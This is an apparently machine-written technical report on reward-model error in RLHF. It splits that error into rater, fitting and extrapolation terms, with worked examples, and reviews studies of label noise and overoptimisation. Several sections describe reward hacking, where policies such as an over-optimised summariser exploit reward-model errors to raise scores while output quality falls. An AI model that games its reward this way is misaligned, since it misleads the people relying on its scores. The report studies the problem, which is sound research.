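# How much of a reward model's error comes from raters, from fitting and from extrapolation

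## From human comparisons to a score that a system is trained to raise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when good work is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. Nobody has a formula for a good summary of a long letter, for example, but most readers can pick the better of two. Developers turn many thousands of these choices into a scoring rule, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

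The scoring rule is itself a trained model, called the reward model, which takes any output and returns a number. It replaces human judgement during training because asking people at every step would be far too slow and expensive. Its scores are sometimes wrong, and these errors matter more than in most uses of a predictive model because training searches for outputs that score highly. Training reinforces those outputs equally whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them.

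Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their choices. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe systems in which a language model, rather than a person, makes the comparisons, and others, mostly for mathematics and coding, in which an automatic checker replaces the reward model. They regard such checkers as a complement to human feedback, since a checker captures only a narrow part of quality and is of little use for judging tone or helpfulness.

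### From picks to scores

The system being trained is called the policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI give a good worked example in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They made a starting policy by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the users' own versions, and paid labellers to choose the better of two. Their dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

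To get from picks to scores, they needed a rule linking the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r̂(A) for the reward model's score for answer A. Then:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(A) − r̂(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

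Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 when the model scores the rater's choice 1 point above the alternative and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below, so fitting adjusts the parameters most in response to comparisons the model gets wrong. In practice, developers take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number.

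Only differences in score enter the formula, as Liu and colleagues stress. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score means nothing in isolation. Stiennon's team shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Some errors are therefore harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a reward model overrates every output by the same constant but still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no damage. Errors do harm when they differ between outputs, above all when they favour the outputs towards which training moves the policy.

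### Training against the score

Developers then keep the reward model fixed and train the policy. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small. They ran it for a million episodes of one summary each, or about fifteen summaries for every comparison in their dataset.

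Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began. Developers usually subtract a penalty for the distance:

reward = r̂(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and β sets the weight of the penalty. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting policy. The log ratio, averaged over the trained policy's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical, and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

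The final 1.3-billion-parameter summariser ended up 18 nats from its starting point. This means that training made its summaries, on (geometric) average, e¹⁸ or about 65 million times more probable. A summary can have up to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and at that length, raising the probability of each token by a factor of about 1.5 is enough for an increase of this size.

The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing. It also keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the scores can be trusted only within some distance of that data. A smaller β lets the policy move further. In three of the project's runs against one reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 let the policy move 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

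The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each output its starting probability multiplied by exp(r̂/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.05, if one output scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a small mistake in the scores can cause a large change in behaviour.

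There is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it needs no further training. In best-of-n, one draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This too amounts to a new policy, and its distance from the old one has a standard formula:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula by ranking all possible outputs by score and expressing each rank as a fraction u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n draws gives the formula. The result is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. Beyond small n, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats.

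Researchers long treated this formula as the exact value of the divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat, which is a fair assumption for free text of some length but a poor one for yes-or-no answers.

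KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain. Stiennon's team had already found, similarly, that labellers rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally when their average scores were equal, even though the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence.

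### When the score rises and the summaries get worse

Stiennon and colleagues knew their reward model was imperfect and wanted to find out how far they could optimise a policy against it before its scores became useless. They took an earlier version, with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and trained policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

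Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted and kept falling. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

A policy 250 nats from its starting point writes odd summaries. One user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a misspelt plea for a change of policy. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a quarrel over rent use much the same phrases, including the triple question marks. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, but the policy had evidently learned a template that the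 reward model scored highly almost regardless of subject.

When the reward model's score keeps rising while measured quality falls, Gao and colleagues call it overoptimisation. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human labels cost too much for them to trace the effect in detail, so they used a large fixed reward model, the "gold" model, to stand in for true quality and supply all the labels. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over the starting policy was close to d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants for a given reward model. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under the formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches four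 times its value at the peak.

Quality often rises and then falls, but an imperfect reward model does not always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or dip and then recover, depending on the conditions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem also appears in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

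The summarisation curve comes from models that are tiny by current standards, and it does not show where the peak would lie for a system built today. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the amount of KL divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

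### What the curve leaves open

The fall in the summarisation experiment could come from distance, from a longer search among familiar kinds of output, or from both. The reward model's training data included summaries from optimised policies, but none of those policies lay more than 3.2 nats from its starting point, and the worst samples came from a policy at 250 nats. A policy under stronger optimisation has also had more chance to find outputs of a familiar kind on which the reward model's fit was poor from the beginning. Both explanations predict a rise followed by a fall.

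Rater mistakes are even harder to detect from the curve, because the measure of quality was the labellers' own preference. If the labellers shared a bias towards confident-sounding summaries, it would have affected both the training labels and the final evaluations, and a policy that exploited it would have looked successful. The true quality of the summaries could have started to fall before the curve did.

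Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n on ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE involves no raters and no fitting, but summary quality still rose and then fell as optimization increased, and it peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward models. A fall in quality is therefore not, on its own, evidence of bad labels or too few of them.

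Casper and colleagues sort the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in collecting feedback, fitting the reward model or training the policy. Errors in the score can be divided in a similar way. The raters may have preferred the worse answer, through carelessness or because something about it misled most of them. The reward model may have learned the wrong pattern from sound judgments because it was trained on a limited number of them. Or training may have led the policy to outputs unlike any the raters compared, where their judgments did not constrain the score.

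## Writing the divergence as a sum of three errors

Measuring how much each source contributes requires errors that add up to the total, and defining those errors takes three scores for every output. True quality, q, is how good the output is by the standard the designers intend. The rater target, h, is the score that the raters' verdicts would support if they labelled every possible output without limit. The reward model's score is r̂.

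The rater target is hypothetical but definite. It depends on who the raters are, what instructions they get and how long they have for each comparison. Raters can disagree for good reasons, and Liu and colleagues point out that somebody then has to decide whether the aim is to satisfy the average person, a particular group or some compromise. That decision is part of defining q. Once the designers have made it, any remaining difference between h and q is rater error.

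The reward model overrates an output by r̂ − q. Adding and subtracting h divides this into two pieces, (h − q) and (r̂ − h). The second piece divides again according to whether the training data cover the output. Writing E for the average over everything the policy produces:

E[r̂ − q] = E[h − q] + E[(r̂ − h) · covered] + E[(r̂ − h) · uncovered]

Here "covered" equals 1 for outputs that the data cover and 0 for the rest, and "uncovered" is the reverse. The terms on the right are rater error, fitting error and extrapolation error. Since h cancels, the equation is exact regardless of how large the errors are or how they are related.

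The averages are taken over the policy's outputs rather than the training data, because ordinary prediction error weights each output by how often it occurs in the data, and optimisation changes those frequencies. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly evaluates a fitted reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy.

### Fixing the scale and the boundary

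Comparisons determine only differences in score, so r̂ and h each contain an arbitrary constant, and q may be in different units. The subtraction is meaningful only once all three are on the same scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. They then rescaled each reward model so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible on held-out comparisons. This rescaling was necessary because their labels always favoured the output with the higher gold score, even when the two scores were nearly equal, and so did not reflect the gold model's confidence.

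Adding a constant to r̂ has no effect on training, but it changes the fitting and extrapolation terms. Adding 0.1 to every r̂ raises the total by 0.1, which is divided between the two terms in proportion to the policy's covered and uncovered outputs. As the policy moves towards uncovered outputs, part of that 0.1 moves from the fitting term to the extrapolation term. Anyone reporting the split should therefore fix the constant beforehand.

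The boundary between covered and uncovered outputs is also a convention. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so counting only outputs with zero probability as uncovered would be useless for text. In practice, one sets a threshold on how likely the training distribution was to produce the output. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for example, uses the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data to decide whether a response falls outside it. Raising the threshold moves outputs from covered to uncovered, which shifts error from the fitting term to the extrapolation term and leaves the rater term and the total unchanged.

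### A worked example

Suppose a question has three possible answers. A is correct. B is wrong but confident, and it impresses the raters. C has a form that appears nowhere in the comparisons.

| Answer | q | h | r̂ | h − q | r̂ − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B (confident and wrong) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C (absent from the data) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.1 |

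Before training, the policy gives A 60% of the time, B 38% and C 2%. After training, the proportions are 20%, 40% and 40%. Rater error before training is 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304, since the raters misjudge only B. Fitting error is 0.60 × (−0.1) + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.016, and extrapolation error is 0.02 × 1.1 = 0.022. The same calculations with the final proportions give the second column below.

| | Start | End | Growth |
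|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | 0.304 | 0.320 | 0.016 |
| Fitting error | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| Extrapolation error | 0.022 | 0.440 | 0.418 |
| Total | 0.342 | 0.820 | 0.478 |

The average score rises from 0.946 to 1.10 while average true quality falls from 0.604 to 0.28, so this is a case of overoptimisation.

Rater error makes up 89% of the total at the start, so it explains most of why the reward model overrates the starting policy. The overrating got worse during training mainly because of extrapolation error (C), which makes up 87% of the growth.

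No individual score changed during training. Fitting error nearly quadrupled only because the policy moved from A, which the model slightly underrates, to B, which it overrates. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the drop in a model's performance when its data change into several parts. One part covers this kind of change, in which harder examples that were already common in the training data become more frequent. The paper counts poor performance on rare or unseen examples separately, much as the identity separates extrapolation from fitting.

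The small fitting term at the start is also a little misleading, because the errors on A and B have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The raters prefer A to B, 1.0 to 0.8, but the reward model scores B above A. Averages of signed errors are easy to add together, but they can be close to zero even when a model ranks outputs badly.

### Level and growth

Suppose training reweights outputs exponentially by their score, as the penalised optimum does, with strength λ = 1/β. As λ increases, the average of any error changes at a rate equal to the error's covariance with the score across the policy's current outputs. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves a version of this for a distribution over prompts, and the same calculation applies to outputs. An error that is the same for every output has zero covariance with the score, so its average stays constant however large it is, while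 a small error concentrated in the highest-scoring outputs will grow quickly.

At the starting policy in the example, the covariances with r̂ are 0.016 for rater error, 0.007 for fitting error and 0.008 for extrapolation error. Rater error therefore grows fastest at first, as B's probability rises relative to A's. At the final policy, the covariances are −0.032, −0.004 and 0.088, and rater error is falling because probability is now moving from B to C. Rater error barely differs between the start and the end because it rises and then loses most of that increase. The growth attributed to each source therefore depends on where one starts and stops measuring.

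Some experiments can measure only how much the gap grows. Gao and colleagues shifted both sets of scores to average zero for the starting policy, which also set the gap between them to zero there. Doing the same in the example would subtract 0.342 from the gap throughout. The gap would then run from 0 to 0.478, and the plot would no longer show the 0.304 of rater error present from the start.

### Removing one error changes the others

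The identity describes one fixed policy. Training on corrected scores would produce a different policy, so the final 0.44 does not measure what a developer would gain by eliminating extrapolation error.

With β = 0.1, the penalised optimum is 22% A, 38% B and 40% C, which is very close to the final policy above. Its total error is 0.80. Correcting C's score from 1.3 to 0.2 and training again eliminates C, but most of its probability goes to B, which rises to 63%, so rater error increases from 0.30 to 0.51. The total error falls by only 0.20, and true quality improves from 0.30 to 0.37, which is still low.

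Correcting the fitting error alone does much better, so it is the most valuable error to remove first. It is the smallest of the three terms, accounting for only 0.05 of the total, but removing it restores the raters' preference for A over B. B then falls to 5% of outputs, which also removes most of the rater error. The total drops by 0.34 and true quality rises to 0.65.

If the developer removes all three errors in turn, the amount credited to each depends on the order:

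| Order of removal | Rater | Fitting | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater, fitting, extrapolation | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Extrapolation, rater, fitting | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fitting, extrapolation, rater | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Each row adds up to 0.80, apart from rounding. The negative entry occurs because the policy almost always gives A once the other errors are removed, and the reward model scores A 0.1 too low. Removing that last error raises the total from −0.10 to zero.

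Averaging over all six possible orders (the Shapley value in game theory) gives 0.18, 0.21 and 0.41. This treats the three errors evenly, but it is a convention for dividing the total among them and does not predict what any particular remedy would achieve.

The same difficulty occurs outside RLHF. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) explains a change in a model's average loss in two steps, first changing the mix of inputs and then changing the relation between inputs and outcomes. The effect of the second change is therefore measured on the new mix. Reversing the order would measure it on the old mix and would generally give different figures.

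These calculations delete one error and hold the other two fixed, but real remedies can change several at once. Better labels change h, and the model fitted to them has different fitting and extrapolation errors. The data can change too. Many developers collect fresh comparisons from the policy as it trains, and Casper and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which features that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, while those it underrates disappear. Once the policy has stopped producing good alternatives, raters can't vote for them.

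### Where random mistakes go

Rater error, as defined here, leaves out many of the mistakes raters make. If a tired labeller clicks the wrong button, correct labels will outnumber the mistake once enough people label the same comparison. Because h is defined using unlimited labels, these random mistakes don't change which output it ranks higher, though they do pull its predicted probabilities towards 50%. A reward model trained on limited data partly learns the wrong labels, so random mistakes appear in r̂ − h as fitting error. The rater term can therefore be small even when raters are careless.

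*BA-DPO* (2026) formalizes the distinction for a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. It writes each annotator's bias as the average bias plus an individual deviation. A reward function can completely absorb the effect of the average, which depends only on the prompt and the response. No policy can represent the effect of the deviation, because that effect depends on who gave the label, and the policy does not receive this information.

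But carelessness does not always average out. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. Raters always value the first at 1. They value the second at 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, although raters value the second at 4 on average. Each oversight may be random, but collecting more labels only makes the majority's preference for the first kind more certain. This mistake belongs to h, so it counts as rater error.

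### Who scores the final outputs

An experimenter cannot observe q directly, so they have to subtract some measurement of quality from r̂. If the same kind of raters, under the same conditions, also judge the trained policy's outputs, that measurement is h. The measured gap is then r̂ − h, which does not include rater error, however large that error is.

In the example, the measured gap would go from 0.038 to 0.50 rather than from 0.342 to 0.82. A policy that always answered B would have an even smaller measured gap, 0.2, and the raters would score it at 0.8, although every answer would be wrong. The labellers' curve in the summarisation experiment by Stiennon's team has this limitation. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is both the training signal and the evaluation signal, so failures in the two are correlated.

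In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model provides both the labels and the final scores, a design that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also describes. This makes h equal to q by construction, so rater error is absent rather than hidden. The gold model also labelled every pair without randomness, which excludes random mistakes. Any overoptimisation they found must therefore come from fitting or extrapolation. They name the absence of rater error as the main limitation of their work, since real labellers may choose options that only appear to match what they want. Their results don't measure how large rater error is in practice.

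Measuring rater error requires a final judge that is better than the raters who supplied the training labels. Known correct answers or experts with much more time can fill this role. An experimenter who uses a gold model can corrupt the training labels in a known way and keep the original scores for the final evaluation.

### What published decompositions leave out

Several groups have divided up a reward model's error, but in different ways from this report and from each other, and others treat it as a single quantity. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines one "proxy gap" between the learned reward and the true objective. In their April 2026 statistical account of reward hacking, Liu and colleagues write true utility as the learned score plus one error term. They are mainly concerned that, even if the error is small on average over the training comparisons, optimisation may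 concentrate the policy on outputs where it is large, including some that were absent from the data.

They also measure a slightly different harm, the gap between the true utility of the top-scoring output and that of the best available one. In the example, C has the top score and a true quality of 0.2, so the loss is 0.8, while the reward model overrates C by 1.1. Subtracting a constant from every score would shrink the overrating but leave the loss unchanged. The account has no term for the origin of the error, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to replace the raters or collect more data.

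Gao and colleagues offer an interpretation with two parts, taken from a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The "regressional" part is what happens when the score equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true quality of an output with score s is

s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

With equal variances, half of any increase in score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao's team did observe a decline, so they concluded that there was another cause or that the noise broke these assumptions. They expected the main cause to be the "extremal" part, in which the reward model fails on outputs unlike its training data. The two parts resemble fitting and extrapolation error, but the team inferred them from the shape of the curves and did not measure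 them separately.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates fitting error from extrapolation error more formally. It first bounds a reward model's estimation error on outputs from the same distribution as its training data, then extends the bound to outputs from a different distribution. Both bounds concern how well the model learns from the comparisons, and neither covers errors in the comparisons themselves.

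A fuller decomposition comes from Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They bound the difference between the objective a developer computes and the true one by the sum of a sampling error, a reward shift error and a KL clipping error. The sampling error comes from evaluating the policy on a finite number of prompts and outputs. It has nothing to do with the number of human comparisons, so it is not fitting error under another name. The clipping error arises because developers often cap extreme values in the KL penalty to keep training stable, and it persists however much data they use. Only the reward shift error concerns the reward model's scores:

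reward shift error ≤ C · √L

L is the mean squared difference between r̂ and the true reward on the training distribution. The coverage coefficient C is the root mean square, over the same distribution, of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the training distribution. C equals 1 if the two distributions match and increases as they diverge.

Suppose that, unlike in the example, the training data had contained the three answers in the starting policy's proportions. Then the coefficient C is 2.9, √L is 0.64 and the bound is 1.87, which is valid but loose, since the true figure is 0.82. About 93% of L comes from answer B, where the raters' mistake of 0.8 and the model's own mistake of 0.2 appear only as their sum. The bound merges rater error with fitting error because Tang and colleagues measure training error against true reward. It also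 requires every output of the trained policy to have had some chance of appearing in the data. If answer C is absent, as the example supposes, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless in the case where extrapolation is worst.

Their analysis distinguishes prompts from responses, which the identity does not. The coverage coefficient is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for the policy's responses. A reward model can have to extrapolate because users ask new kinds of question, even if the policy answers in a familiar style, and the remedy for that differs from the remedy for unfamiliar responses.

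*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) has an explicit term for label quality, which most of the others lack. It bounds how far a trained agent falls short of a human's own policy using three quantities: the shift in the situations the agent meets, the quality of the preference labels and the optimisation error. Because the bound measures the agent against the human's policy, it does not count mistakes that the human makes consistently.

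*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the supervisor's error from the learner's. In weak-to-strong alignment, a weaker model labels the data used to train a stronger one, so the weak model takes the place of the raters. The paper shows that the strong model's root-mean-square error is at most the weak model's plus the root-mean-square disagreement between the two. The two terms of this bound correspond to h − q and r̂ − h. But squared errors do not add as signed errors do. For answer B, the squares of 0.8 and 0.2 sum to 0.68, while the square of the whole error is 1.0. The remaining 0.32 comes from both sources jointly.

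They then break the weak model's mean squared error into parts:

squared bias + variance of the predicted reward + variance of the true reward − 2 × their covariance

For the starting policy in the example, these four terms contribute 0.117, 0.005, 0.236 and 0.052, for a total of 0.410. More than half of the total is variation in true quality among the answers, which is not an error. The terms describe the statistical pattern of the errors rather than their causes. For instance, the raters' misjudgement of B both increases the bias and lowers the covariance.

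Osooli and colleagues calculate all of this on the weak model's outputs and treat human labels as the truth. Their calculation therefore leaves out errors on new outputs from the strong model and mistakes by the people who trained the weak one. In experiments with four training pipelines on two datasets, the variance of the strong model's confidence best predicted how often its errors were confident when the weak model was unsure, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They call the result exploratory because it comes from only eight settings.

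## Random labelling mistakes

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but slips of attention reverse a quarter of all labels, regardless of which answer the rater preferred. A then receives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of this share, so A still scores higher than B, but the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

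It now takes far more labels to establish that order. If a share p of labels favours A, the number required to put that share a fixed number of standard errors above 50% is proportional to

p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

This is 1.78 at p = 0.8 and 10.1 at p = 0.65, so the flips multiply the number of labels needed by about 5.7. For a margin of two standard errors, that number rises from about 7 to about 40. More generally, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.25 the distance halves, which multiplies the number of labels needed by 4 because the formula divides by the distance squared. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the numerator, because votes vary more when they are closer to an even split.

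A developer who collected only five labels for this pair would get the wrong majority 6% of the time without the flips and 24% of the time with them. Many datasets contain just one label per pair, so mistakes have to average out across similar pairs. A few reversed labels will barely change the fitted scores if the training data include hundreds of cases in which a clear answer beat a muddled one, but they can change the scores a lot if there are only a handful. Random mistakes therefore count mainly as fitting error.

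Random labelling mistakes distort the scale of the scores even with unlimited data. If 25% of labels are flipped, even a clearly better answer can receive at most 75% of the labels, so no score gap can exceed 1.10. For a pair on which 99% of careful raters agree, the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.07. Smaller gaps make the policy move less at a given β. The developer can lower β to compensate, but only roughly, because the flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

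### Mistakes that cluster on hard pairs

Real raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. The consequences depend on why those pairs are hard.

Two answers may be hard to compare because they are almost equally good. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model this by dividing the true score gap by a constant ω before converting it to a probability. With ω = 2, the better answer gets 67% of the labels instead of 80% when the gap is 1.39, but still gets 95% when the gap is 6. This noise does less harm than uniform flipping because it divides every gap by the same number. With enough data, the fitted scores are the true ones on a smaller scale, and the developer can undo the effect exactly by dividing β by ω.

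Random labelling mistakes do more harm when raters tend to miss a large advantage in one answer. Suppose half the pairs differ only in tone and half only in whether the arithmetic is right, and 80% of careful raters would favour the better answer in both. Hurried raters reverse 5% of the labels on tone and 45% of those on arithmetic. The average flip rate is still 25%, but the score gap is now 1.21 for tone and 0.12 for arithmetic. A reward model that adds up the two qualities will give good tone ten times the weight of correct arithmetic, and will score a pleasant wrong answer above a blunt right one.

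Every majority in those data was correct, but more labels of the same sort would not remove the distortion. It therefore belongs to the rater target, like the overlooked merits in the example from Casper and colleagues. Limited data make it worse, because just establishing the preference for correct arithmetic takes about 27 times as many labels as it would if the flips were uniform.

Im and Li's main theorem concerns methods that need no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct label, and that training stops early. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

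c · exp(−dγ² / [5(2 + γ)])

for every flip rate up to ½ − O([(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N)). Here N is the number of examples, d is the dimension of the representations, γ measures how tightly they cluster and c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the bound itself. It matters only through the threshold, which approaches 50% as N grows. For loosely clustered data, they find that N must grow at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], ignoring logarithmic terms. This contains the same factor as the arithmetic above, and comes to 4 times as many examples at 25% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

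The result also holds, with small adjustments, for mistakes that depend on the score gap. Im and Li remark that they expect it to apply, using the average rate, when flip rates differ between examples, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. The tone and arithmetic example shows why the average may be a poor guide for a reward model. The theorem also concerns a single boundary between two clusters, while a reward model weighs many qualities against each other.

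### How often raters disagree with each other and with themselves

The easiest way to estimate how often raters make mistakes is to measure how often they agree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. If every pair had one right answer and two raters erred independently at rate ε, they would agree on (1 − ε)² + ε² of the pairs, so 73% agreement would mean an error rate of about 16%. Both assumptions are doubtful. The true error rate could be higher if raters tend to make the same mistakes, or lower if some disagreements reflect different tastes.

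Taste probably accounts for much of the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair and found substantial splits over which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These percentages are not flip rates, because MultiPref has four raters per pair, and independent mistakes at a rate of only 12% would split about 39% of pairs.

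They also classified the causes of the disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while factual errors and similar faults in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preference. This is hard to confirm from the answers alone, because a rater who likes detail and one who mistakes length for quality would both pick the longer answer.

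Asking the same person twice removes differences of taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20% by the formula above. Consistency was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This difference is consistent with mistakes clustering on close pairs, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors. Moving to "about the same" also seems to have counted as inconsistent, so probably fewer than 32% of the comparisons were outright reversals.

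Inconsistent ratings may not cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

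The more consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. Some of the difference may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, however, part of what looks like carelessness would remain however many extra labels were collected, and would count as rater error.

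### Relabelling by experts

Much of the relabelling work concerns HH-RLHF, a large set of comparisons from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 of these pairs, adding the options "both are good" and "both are bad". The majority preferred the originally rejected reply in 25% of pairs and called both replies bad in another 25%. The majority therefore reversed at least a third of the original labels on pairs where it preferred one reply.

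The 25% rate is high, but the sample is small, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 32%. The relabellers were experts in RLHF but not necessarily in the subjects of the conversations. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.46. When both replies in a pair were bad, the original rater may have had to choose almost at random, so it makes little sense to call the label right or wrong.

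Yeh and colleagues attribute 2% of the cases with low agreement to plain mislabelling, and 94% to subjective questions or differences in criteria and thresholds. The 2% is not the error rate of the whole dataset. All three experts would spot an obvious mislabelling, so it would rarely be among the cases on which they disagreed.

Raters' mistakes can be measured more reliably against a known reward than against an expert's opinion. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with the true reward in two datasets from Adroit, a set of control tasks for a simulated robot hand. The labels contradict the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Raters who guessed at random would be wrong only half the time, so unless the samples were small, the raters must have shared a misjudgement or applied a different standard from the reward. The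 paper nevertheless treats the disagreement as noise.

### Labels flagged by a model

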